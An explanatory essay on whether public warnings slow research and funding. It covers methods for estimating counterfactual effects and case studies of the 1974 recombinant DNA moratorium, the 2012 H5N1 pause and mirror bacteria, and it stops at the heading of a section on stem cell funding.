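# Do Public Warnings About a Technology Slow Its Research and Funding?

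## What a warning could change, and how to measure it

Scientists have several times warned the public that their own field could do serious harm. Molecular biologists did so in 1974 over recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms and is the basis of genetic engineering. Physicists warned about nuclear weapons, and some virologists about experiments that make viruses spread more easily. Campaigners, including scientists, gave similar warnings about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. In the 2020s the subject became AI, and many of those warning about it run or work for the companies that build it.

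A public warning is a statement by scientists, officials or campaigners that a technology could cause serious harm, made to change what others do. Checking whether a field shrank after a warning is a very poor way to tell whether the warning slowed research or reduced funding. Warnings usually coincide with other events that could affect the field, and most fields that draw warnings are growing fast, so a warning can slow a field considerably even though the field still grows every year.

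### Warnings, accidents, opposition and rules

A warning consists only of words, whereas an accident is a physical event, such as a reactor losing its coolant, and can happen in a field that nobody had warned about. Organised opposition is people acting together for months or years to march, sue, boycott, lobby and block building sites. A legal rule is a requirement that the state will enforce. People confuse these because any of them can lead to the others, but they affect laboratories differently. For example, a scientist can ignore a warning without penalty but may lose a licence for ignoring a rule.

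Moratoriums and funding pauses are borderline cases. A moratorium is a halt to some kind of work, usually temporary. Scientists can agree on one among themselves, or a government can impose one as a legal rule. A funding pause is a funder's decision to stop paying for a kind of research. The research stays legal, so anyone with other funding can continue it.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is a good test of whether these distinctions are useful. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, judged that the radiation from it was unlikely to kill anyone. But the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant, and stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and greater public opposition to nuclear power followed. Nuclear power's troubles after 1979 could be blamed on earlier warnings, the accident,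 the protest movement or the regulators, because the timing fits all of them.

### The chain from warning to outcome

Kasperson and colleagues described in general terms how a signal about risk spreads. It starts with an event or a report. Scientists, news media, activist groups, public agencies and people's friends then pass the signal on, each strengthening or weakening it. People interpret what reaches them and act on it. Their actions have further consequences, such as lost sales, political pressure, new regulation, higher insurance costs, and suspicion of other technologies that look similar. News of these consequences then spreads in the same way.

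How strongly the public reacts to an event depends largely on what it seems to reveal about the hazard. A train wreck that kills many people may disturb few others, because everyone thinks they understand trains. A small mishap in a recombinant DNA laboratory could cause far more alarm, since people may conclude that nobody has the hazard under control. An official's resignation on grounds of conscience suggests that managers are hiding something. Signals can also fade, and the paper's examples of underrated hazards include indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, all well documented when it appeared. A correct, public warning backed by good evidence can therefore still have little effect.

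Kasperson and colleagues offered this as a framework and left open whether it could predict anything. They also built it to explain public alarm, and research has shorter routes that need no alarmed public at all:

- Scientists may hold back of their own accord, in which case research slows before any budget does.
- Public funders may attach conditions to their money or stop paying.
- Fear may bring new money in, as when a government decides that it must have a weapon, or the defence against one, before an enemy does.
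- The public may refuse the product and press for regulation. This hits use first, and research later if companies see no market left.
- Researchers may turn to a version of the technology that they think is safer.
- Private investors may leave, or may decide that anything so powerful is worth owning.

Timing complicates the investor route. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a 2023 study from a research group that works on the future of AI, argues that young technologies depend on hype to attract venture capital and talent, and that a ban dispels it. Capital leaves quickly and may return quickly, but people who have changed careers are slower to return. This argument is about bans, though, and investors have much less reason to pull out over a warning if they don't expect a ban to follow.

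The chain ends in four outcomes: money, research output, capability and deployment. Money means grants, company budgets and venture capital. Research output includes papers, patents and citations. Capability is what the most advanced version of a technology can do, and deployment is putting the technology to use, by building reactors, planting crops or releasing a model. These outcomes can change separately. A country can stop building reactors while its engineers go on designing better ones. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that if only AI deployment were halted, companies could still learn from training new models. But it also notes that revenue from AI products pays for more research, so a long enough halt to deployment would probably affect capability eventually.

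### Four claims about AI warnings

Commentators disagree about how warnings affect AI research. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, says that a "doomer narrative" deters investment that could make AI safer, according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA CEO says the AI "doomer narrative" blocks investments*. Axios' *Open letters can't slow AI's juggernaut* (2024) argues that warnings have no effect because signatures cannot sway companies with so much money. A critic writing in Salon (2024) argues that warnings speed research up, and blames the most vocal doomsayers for starting and sustaining the race they fear. A fourth view is that warnings work only by leading to rules. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly say they cannot safely slow the race on their own and want outside restraints.

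Warnings about a technology could speed up its development by attracting engineers and funders. *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* suggests that engineers who hear that AI could end the world may decide that it is a fascinating problem, a race, or inevitable, and go to work on it, while funders may see a huge opportunity. The essay's main evidence is a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for predicting catastrophe from AI, "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. One executive's remark is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible enough to need testing.

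These claims are more compatible than they sound. Huang's complaint concerns investment that would improve safety, which could shrink even as total spending soars. A warning could also draw money to the frontier and, some years later, lead to a rule that delays deployment. It could also slow research without halting it. No pause followed the March 2023 open letter that asked for one, but that is equally consistent with the letter having no effect and with it delaying the field by a few weeks.

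### The counterfactual problem

The effect of a warning is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody ever observes the second, which is called the counterfactual.

The ideal test would compare the same field with and without the warning. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, a study of US funding restrictions on stem cell research, explain why such a comparison is rarely possible in science policy, even approximately. Each line of research is different, so it is hard to separate a policy's effect from the peculiarities of the field it applied to. They give the example of researchers on long, unrestricted grants who do riskier work. The grants may make them bolder, or bolder researchers may seek out such grants.

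The problem is worse with warnings, because growth prompts them. Pacing the Frontier (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (the ones building the most capable general-purpose models), asked for tools to slow development because those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace, arguing that capabilities were outrunning safeguards, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. By April, before either statement, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. Anyone who compares the years before and after such statements will see faster progress after them, and may mistake the growth that prompted the warnings for an effect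 of them.

Furman and colleagues also describe the kind of event that would allow a clean measurement. It should have a definite date, affect one well-defined area of research and take that area by surprise. Warnings meet these conditions poorly because they appear over years, concern whole technologies and are quite often written by the people they are meant to restrain. A change in funding rules has a date and a text, so the most reliable estimates tend to come from rules and conditions on money. Applying those estimates to warnings requires a further argument that the warning caused the rule.

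### Difference-in-differences

The usual way to estimate a counterfactual is to borrow it from a similar group that the event left alone. Difference-in-differences does this by comparing the change in the affected group with the change in the other. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it arguably the most popular design for studying cause and effect without a controlled experiment. With $Y$ for the average outcome, $A$ for the affected group and $C$ for the comparison group, the estimate is

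$$\hat{\tau} = (Y_{A,\text{after}} - Y_{A,\text{before}}) - (Y_{C,\text{after}} - Y_{C,\text{before}})$$

*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out the reasoning behind difference-in-differences step by step. The affected group's level before the event, plus the change in the comparison group, gives an estimate of where the affected group would have ended up without the event. The estimated effect is the affected group's actual level after the event minus that estimate.

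Research fields tend to grow by percentages, so ratios often suit them better than differences:

$$R = \frac{Y_{A,\text{after}} / Y_{A,\text{before}}}{Y_{C,\text{after}} / Y_{C,\text{before}}}$$

In a hypothetical case, a rule restricts one field, whose output grows from 100 papers a year to 120, while a similar field without the rule grows from 100 to 200. The ratio of their growth is 1.2 divided by 2, or 0.6. Output in the restricted field rose by a fifth, but it is 40% below what the similar field's growth would have led one to expect. Defenders of the rule could accurately cite the increase, and opponents the shortfall.

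Differences and ratios both give an expected figure of 200 because both fields started at 100. They would give different results if the restricted field were smaller and grew from 50 to 60 papers. Measured by ratios, it should have doubled to 100, so it is 40% short. Measured by differences, it should have gained 100 papers like its neighbour and reached 150, so it is 60% short. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) works out the conditions under which this choice makes no difference. Roth and colleagues say these conditions seldom hold outside randomised experiments. A percentage shortfall is therefore hard to interpret unless its author says how growth was measured.

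#### Parallel trends

The calculation works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. A field can be larger, richer or more fashionable than its comparison group, as long as that advantage would have stayed constant.

Assuming that both fields would have grown at the same rate is a strong assumption when one drew a warning because it was about to take off. If the restricted field in the example would have tripled on its own to 300 papers, its actual output of 120 is a loss of 180, or 60%. The comparison field only doubled, so using it as the baseline would put the loss at 80. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years, but Roth and colleagues caution that such checks often lack the statistical power to detect a difference that matters. These checks also cannot reveal the effect of a breakthrough that arrives in the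 same year as the warning.

#### No anticipation

One assumption is that people did not change their behaviour in expectation of the event. This is doubtful when the event is a rule, because a public warning is practically an announcement that a rule may be coming.

Suppose the warning had already cut the restricted field's output from 100 to 90 by the baseline year. Doubling from 90 gives an expected 180, and 120 is 33% below that. The true loss from the warning and rule together is still 40%, but the estimate misses the part the warning caused because the baseline already includes it. If scientists instead hurried to finish experiments before the rule came in and pushed the baseline up to 110, the estimate would be 45%. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) addresses the problem that early differences between two groups may come from anticipation,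 from trends that were never parallel, or from both. It sets limits on each and tests whether the conclusion still holds. Sometimes the conclusion holds under some combinations of limits and fails under others.

#### An unaffected comparison group, and displacement

Displacement is the movement of discouraged research to another country, funder, institution or topic. It ruins the comparison because the work often moves to the places an analyst would choose for comparison.

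Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, shows the direction of the error. The method subtracts the event's effect on the comparison group from the estimate. If the two fields in the earlier example are the same science in two countries, and 20 of the second country's 200 papers came from people who had left the first, then both countries would have published 180 papers without the rule. The restricted country has lost 60 papers, or 33%. The standard calculation reports a loss of 80, or 40%, because it counts the 20 emigrant papers both as missing at home and as normal growth abroad. The world has lost 40 papers out of 360, or 11%. The 33% figure is relevant to what one country's scientists can do, while a figure nearer 11% is relevant to whether humanity acquires a dangerous technology.

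Fear can also spread to the comparison group, which pushes the error the other way and makes the warning's effect look too small. Kasperson and colleagues describe how the Swiss authorities recalled a soft cheese, Vacherin Mont d'Or, for bacterial contamination. French producers expected to benefit, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, fell by more than a quarter. An economist who measured the damage to the Swiss against French sales would have greatly underestimated it. The same error occurs when a warning about one branch of biology also makes funders nervous about the neighbouring branch used for comparison.

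Choosing a more distant comparison field can change the result. Butts describes this problem in two studies of US Empowerment Zones, a federal scheme of business incentives for poor neighbourhoods. One study compared the zones with distant areas that had applied and lost, and found a significant fall in poverty. The other compared them with neighbourhoods within a thousand feet and found no significant effect. Both can be right if the zones also helped people in those nearby neighbourhoods. Similarly, people leaving a restricted research field are most likely to move to the field most similar to it, which distorts a comparison between the two. A field remote enough to avoid this may never have followed the same trend as the restricted one.

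Frontier AI may have no comparison group that a warning leaves unaffected. The companies compete in one world market and hire from the same pool, and a warning reaches all of them on the same day. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026), which ranks spillovers among the main unresolved problems of policy evaluation, considers forecasts as another way to estimate the counterfactual. The analyst projects the field's past trend forward and measures how far the actual outcome departs from it. This avoids using a contaminated comparison group, but the estimate then depends entirely on the projected trend.

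### How a short delay hides in fast growth

Suppose that a field's capability doubles every $T$ years, and that a warning costs it a delay of $d$ years which it never makes up. At any later date it stands where it would otherwise have stood $d$ years earlier. It is therefore at a fraction $2^{-d/T}$ of its trend, and the shortfall is

$$1 - 2^{-d/T}$$

If a field's capability doubles every year and a warning sets it back six months, the field ends up $1 - 2^{-0.5}$, or 29%, less capable than it would have been without the warning. A year after the warning, it is still 41% more capable than it was on the day, so an observer who saw only this growth would not notice the loss.

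| Lasting delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| 3 months | 26% | 16% | 3% |
| 6 months | 45% | 29% | 7% |
| 12 months | 70% | 50% | 13% |

The seven-month column has a real counterpart in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which cites that doubling time, for 2019 to 2025, for the length of software task that AI agents complete half the time. The formula can also convert a shortfall into a delay. A 40% shortfall, as in the two invented fields, corresponds to a delay of about 0.74 of a doubling time, or roughly nine months if the field doubles yearly.

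Percentages of AI capability can mislead, however. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. A model that handles tasks half as long is not half as capable in any deeper sense, and a different test would give a different percentage for the same delay. Months of delay hold up better because a month is the same unit on every test. Percentage changes in funding or in the number of papers do not have this problem.

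The delay is hard to detect. A field that doubles every year grows eightfold in three years, or 5.7-fold if it loses six months. But a field that doubles every 14.4 months and loses no time also grows 5.7-fold in three years, so an analyst who can't tell whether the doubling time is 12 or 14.4 months can't tell a six-month loss from none. Acceleration makes detection even harder. If the doubling time drops from twelve months to eight at the moment of the warning, and the warning still delays the field by six months, the field grows 4.8-fold in the next two years, compared with fourfold on the old trend. It is then ahead of forecasts based on the old trend, even though it is 41% smaller than it would have been without the warning.

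Besides causing a single delay, a warning might lower a field's growth rate, and the shortfall would then grow over time. If a field that had doubled every year began doubling every two years, it would be 29% below trend after one year, 50% after two and 75% after four. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models a similar effect in AI. It assumes that progress in algorithms depends on computing power for experiments, so halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the task length that AI can manage. In its illustrative scenario, AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is contestable, since it rules out AI research that speeds itself up through software alone.

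### Catching up afterwards

These calculations assume that the delay is permanent. If the field later makes up some of the lost time, the formula should include only the delay that remains. A field six months behind has a shortfall of 29%, which falls to 16% once it has recovered three of those months and to zero once it has recovered all six. The same pause can therefore look serious in one study and harmless in another that used later data. Someone who began measuring on the day the pause ended would also wrongly conclude that it had sped the field up, because a field that normally doubles in a year grows 2.8-fold in a year when it also makes up six lost months.

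Whether AI would catch up after a pause depends on what happens during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory whose computing power keeps growing while it waits, so that once it resumes, it passes later milestones faster than it would have without the pause. AI Impacts' post on the cruxes places the answer somewhere between full recovery and none. Computing power can accumulate unused, but a very large training run goes better for a company that did a somewhat smaller one the year before, and a company that has stopped also misses out on revenue and AI tools that would have helped it progress.

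The historical evidence somewhat favors the view that a pause in technical progress causes lasting delay. For its study of other technologies, AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for cases where growth sped up after a pause with an outside cause. It found one, the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the war and didn't fully resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car first took the record. Even then, the record didn't quite return to its old trend. This is weaker evidence than the number of graphs suggests, because bans that begin abruptly and then end completely are rare, so there were few chances to see a recovery. The study's point about inputs may matter more for AI. Car racers buy almost none of the world's jet engines, so the engines kept improving without them. But AI companies are among the main buyers of the chips they depend on, and if they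 stopped buying, the chips would probably improve more slowly too.

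## When scientists pause their own work: recombinant DNA, bird flu and mirror life

A self-imposed pause by scientists is the most direct way for a warning to slow research. The best-documented example began in July 1974, when eleven American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The moratorium lasted seven months. The safety rules that replaced it stayed strict for almost four years and probably delayed research more than the moratorium did.

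### The Berg letter

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer course about an experiment she was planning. She wanted to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and put the experiment off.

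Joining DNA from different organisms was laborious then, and few laboratories could do it. Within two years Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had made it easy, using an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the loose ends stick to other DNA cut the same way. When Boyer described the work at a conference in June 1973, someone called out that it was now possible to combine any DNA, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

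The committee had real experiments to worry about. Other scientists were writing in to ask for plasmids, small rings of DNA that can carry foreign genes into bacteria and copy themselves there. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some were planning the same kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up.

The committee's letter, which Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in the journal *Science*, asked for much less than a halt to the field. It asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

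- Type 1 would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that such strains did not already have.
- Type 2 would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

In the letter, Berg and colleagues asked biologists to think carefully before putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop such experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result.

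### Asilomar

About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Sixteen journalists attended. The working groups had to sort experiments by danger with very little evidence, and the experiments that could have supplied more were often the ones they wanted to restrict.

Tempers were short, and on the second day James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and signed the Berg letter, called for the moratorium to end without the kind of categorical restrictions that one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked what had changed in six months. On the third evening a law professor explained how the courts might treat scientists and their employers if somebody fell ill. Fredrickson thinks the lawyers' session made the scientists more determined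 to show that they could finish what they had started.

Biological containment, an idea promoted by Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, made agreement easier. It meant working with bacteria and viruses so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. A group of participants stayed up that night and had a design for a safer virus on paper by morning. On the last day an overwhelming majority voted that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the organisers' full statement. NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

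### Guidelines, a city council and Congress

NIH issued its full guidelines in June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains their two containment scales. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, through P3, which required a whole laboratory under negative air pressure, to P4, with airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3. At the middle level, EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. Each experiment needed a certain level on both scales. Few universities had the higher-level laboratories, so many biologists whose experiments required one had to wait for it to be built.

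The guidelines were mandatory only for researchers with NIH funding. Other federal agencies soon adopted them for the work they funded, and most companies chose to comply, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress.

By then the dispute had spread beyond scientists. Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the city council held angry public hearings about it in the summer of 1976. The council halted P3 and P4 work in the city for about seven months while a board of mostly non-scientists studied the matter. In early 1977 the council let the research go ahead under local supervision. This second moratorium for Cambridge's universities was as long as the first but had far less support among the scientists it affected.

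Congress considered going further. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979. Some would have licensed laboratories and researchers, and at least one would have stopped all the research until somebody had assessed the risk. Four committees held long hearings in 1977. Two major bills, one in each chamber, got through committee, but according to Johnson, no bill from those years reached the floor. Several states and localities passed their own rules.

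Meanwhile, NIH was slowly loosening its guidelines. A revised version took effect at the start of 1979. In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with the standard *E. coli* strain, which about 80% of all studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted work with that strain. David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter and helped organise Asilomar, proposed that year to turn the remaining guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. In February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a milder revision that kept the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

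### Why so many complied

Every account agrees that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for a research institute concerned with risks from AI, bases this partly on Berg's own recollection, and no inspectors checked. But a biologist who does a forbidden experiment usually wants to publish it, and rivals would have noticed. There is also direct evidence that people stopped. A month after the letter appeared, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent colleagues a sixteen-page memorandum promising to stop the Type 1 experiments he was already doing.

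Scientists accepted the pause in large part because of who asked for it. The signatories included Boyer and Cohen, whose method everyone else wanted to use, so the people best placed to do the experiments first were promising to hold off. The request was also narrow. Grace reports that the committee kept its list of deferred experiments short partly so that other scientists would accept it. The field was also small enough for a large share of its leaders to fit into one conference hall.

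The letter set no end date. It asked scientists to wait until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them, which could have taken decades. But it also promised a meeting within months, and everybody could see that the meeting would decide whether to resume the work. It was far easier for scientists to wait half a year for their colleagues' decision than to wait for proof of safety.

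There was also little money to lose yet. The conference's published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), describes the techniques as having no practical applications so far but predicts significant ones.

NIH's dominance as a funder better explains why researchers followed the guidelines than why they observed the moratorium, which nobody enforced. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the NIH advisory committee, discusses this in the foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir of the controversy. Most of the money for recombinant DNA research in the 1970s was federal, and researchers knew they could lose their grants if they ignored the guidelines. After Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried in 1980 to treat two patients with recombinant DNA without authorisation, NIH penalised him on his existing grants and for three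 years made new ones harder for him to get.

Relying on goodwill alone worked less well in the same field. In the early 1970s NIH shared some hybrid viruses only with outside scientists who signed a promise to take precautions, and a number of them broke it. Some scientists also broke the guidelines once there was money to be made. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, cites a breach at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene. The near-perfect compliance of 1974 came during a short period when the experiments were scientifically exciting but not yet worth much money.

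### How much time the field lost

Walters judged that Asilomar and the NIH committee together probably set recombinant DNA research back "2 or 3 years at the most". This is the informed opinion of someone who helped run the system and approved of it, and he gives no calculation. The figure is an upper limit and covers the guidelines as well as the moratorium, so it would be wrong to cite it as the delay caused by the Berg letter's seven-month pause alone.

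Those who think the loss was small can point to how quickly the technique was commercialized. Stanford filed for a patent on it in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first company built on recombinant DNA, in 1976. The patent is weak evidence about the pace of research, because it covered work that Cohen and Boyer had done in 1973. US law gave inventors one year from publication to file, so Stanford had to file that month or lose its claim. Genentech is better evidence, at least about investors. Its founders set it up a few months before NIH issued the guidelines, when nobody knew how strict the rules would be or whether Congress would add to them. When the company sold shares to the public in 1980, the price rose from $35 to $89 in twenty minutes.

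Public money grew quickly as well. The US Office of Technology Assessment, in *Government Funding of Basic and Applied Research* (1984), gives the number of NIH projects indexed under "genetic manipulation":

| Fiscal year | Projects | Growth on previous year | Awards ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 546 | – | 61 |
| 1979 | 847 | 55% | 103 |
| 1980 | 1,061 | 25% | 131 |
| 1981 | 1,400 | 32% | 164 |
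| 1982 | 1,588 | 13% | 185 |

The number of projects and the spending on them both almost tripled in four years. Consumer prices rose by nearly half over the same period, so real spending roughly doubled. NIH staff compiled the figures by searching grant applications and progress reports for key words, and some of the projects they counted did not use recombinant DNA.

These figures rule out a severe shortage of money in the field after the warning, but they are very weak evidence on whether research was delayed. They start in 1978, after the moratorium and most of the strict period, so there is no earlier trend to compare them with. Fast growth could also hide a large loss. Projects were doubling about every 2.6 years, and at that rate a field that had permanently lost two years would have 41% fewer projects than it should, while still growing quickly. The biggest jump came in fiscal 1979,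 the year the first relaxation took effect. Pent-up demand would produce that pattern, but so would a new technique spreading through biology or staff getting better at indexing.

The evidence that containment rules hindered research is mostly about particular experiments. From the middle of 1976 to the start of 1979, anyone who wanted to clone genes from mammals faced demanding rules. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard could not meet them at home, so in 1978 it took its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England. The attempt failed. Genentech succeeded first, that same year, using chemically synthesized genes, which were exempt from the strictest rules on human DNA. Yi argues that safety concerns and commercial interests, as well as the science, helped decide who won. The rules changed which laboratory succeeded and by what method, but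 it is much less clear that they changed when human insulin arrived.

The 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for revising them, a fault that made them more burdensome. Walters thinks this mattered more than how strict they were at the start, because any proposal to loosen them could look like a violation. Participants at a 1977 conference largely dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could turn into a dangerous gut bacterium, but the guidelines were not relaxed until the end of 1978. By early 1979 even Singer, one of the earliest advocates of caution, was complaining that the committee was becoming "ponderous".

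Several of the people who had asked for the moratorium came to dislike what followed. Watson turned against any regulation of the work. In interviews that Grace quotes, Boyer called Asilomar "a nightmare" and counterproductive, and Cohen said that people who disagreed had been afraid to speak. Their complaints are good evidence that the process was unpleasant and restricted experiments they thought harmless, but much weaker evidence of how many years were lost, since people whose own work is delayed are likely to feel the delay strongly.

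The moratorium could hardly have delayed the whole field by more than its seven months, and probably delayed it by much less, because most experiments were still allowed. The guidelines could have set the whole field back three years only if they had stopped most of the work for most of the time they were strict, and they did not. A delay of two or three years is believable for the most restricted research, such as experiments with tumour viruses. For recombinant DNA research in general, a delay of months, or perhaps about a year, seems more likely. Nobody has a comparison group good enough to settle the question, partly because other industrial countries tightened and loosened their own rules at about the same time.

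### Whether the pause headed off a harsher law

Many of the scientists at Asilomar hoped to avoid government regulation by regulating themselves. No federal law followed, so the strategy seems to have worked. Berg believes that being open about the danger earned scientists some public trust that they would not have had if someone else had raised the alarm.

But the warning also helped create the demand for a law. The wave of bills and the Cambridge hearings came after the public had learned from the Berg letter, Asilomar and the guidelines that leading biologists were frightened of their own experiments. Fredrickson describes five years of recriminations after a conference that had seemed to settle things, and says the scientists put the freedom they depended on at risk by restricting themselves.

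Silence might not have been safer for the scientists, though. In 1969 the Harvard biologists who first isolated a gene publicly warned about where such work could lead, and by 1975 activist scientists were demanding that the public have a say in any decision on recombinant DNA. Biologists would have heard about SV40 genes in gut bacteria anyway. If the public had first learned of it through a leak or a sick laboratory worker, Congress would have faced an angrier public and had no existing rules to defer to.

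The bills failed for several reasons. Members of Congress disagreed about penalties and about whether federal law should override city rules. Reassuring evidence kept arriving. Berg gives much of the credit to the prospect of commercial products, which he says made people lose interest in a ban. The guidelines probably mattered too, since hesitant legislators could say that NIH was already handling the matter. The seven-month moratorium contributed mainly by making the guidelines possible. A pause with no rules after it would probably not have satisfied Congress for long.

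### Bird flu: sixty days that lasted a year

Virologists also paused some of their own work in 2012. Two laboratories, Ron Fouchier's in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked journals to leave the details out of the two laboratories' papers. The following month Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that could make the virus more transmissible in mammals.

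The researchers had said they would pause for 60 days to give governments time to agree on conditions for such work. That was too short, and the pause lasted just over a year. In January 2013 the researchers declared it over for countries that had settled their rules. Those working in the United States or with US funding still had to wait for the US government, which published its funding criteria the next month. Both laboratories later went back to making flu viruses more transmissible, and in October 2014 the US government imposed its own funding pause.

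In both cases, leading researchers asked for the pause, they named a narrow class of experiments, and a few public funders paid for most of the work. But the timing was worse in 2012. Berg's group wrote before anyone was known to have done the tumour virus experiment, whereas the flu researchers stopped after they had made the viruses and written the papers. The advisory board changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers came out in full by the end of June, while the pause was still in force. The pause delayed follow-up work, but the knowledge that most alarmed the critics spread almost as soon as it would have without the pause.

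The overrun shows that scientists will keep to a voluntary pause well past its deadline, at least when they expect to apply to public funders again. It also gives researchers a reason to be wary the next time someone asks them to pause their work for sixty days.

### Mirror life: a warning before the capability

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet make, whereas the two earlier warnings concerned experiments that laboratories could already do. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses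 and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. The scientists feared that it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

They thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would need major technical advances and a lot of money. They asked scientists not to try to build one, and funders to say they would not pay for such work, unless strong evidence emerged that the bacterium would be safe. Their request did not cover most work on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

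Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota and one of the authors, had been working towards a mirror cell but changed direction after studying the risks. Like Berg in 1971, she was the first researcher known to have stopped, and she did so before the public warning, in response to what colleagues said in private. A study that counted only changes after December 2024 would miss her decision.

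Asilomar set no precedent for acting this early. Grace looked for signs that the organisers were preparing for dangers fifteen or more years off and found almost none. Baltimore recalled that they were fully occupied with what was already possible. Acting early makes restraint much easier, because no one has a nearly finished mirror bacterium to abandon and no company depends on one. Stopping at this stage could also avoid the weakness of the H5N1 pause, which began after the key results existed.

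Scientists who act early have to decide what to stop, which can be difficult. The Berg letter could name two types of experiment, but making a mirror bacterium would depend on research that people want for other reasons, such as building ordinary cells from scratch and making mirror versions of large enzymes. In 2022 a laboratory at Westlake University in China reported a mirror enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, a basic process in all living cells. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where to set limits. Banning only the last step would disrupt little other research, but that step would become easier to take each year, while banning the earlier steps would hinder useful chemistry.

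Reassurance about mirror bacteria will also be harder to get. The recombinant DNA rules were loosened because thousands of experiments had caused no harm. Nobody can build a similar record for mirror bacteria without first making some, so a halt would have to be justified by argument and indirect experiments for as long as it lasted.

The scientists who issued the warning estimated that no one could have built a mirror bacterium by 2026 even without it, so the absence of one two years later is not evidence that the warning worked. Earlier signs would be funders turning down proposals to build mirror cells, and researchers who might have followed Adamala's original plan choosing other problems. The real test of the restraint will come when the remaining steps look easy, as they suddenly did for recombinant DNA in 1973.

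## Conditions on public research money: stem cells and engineered viruses

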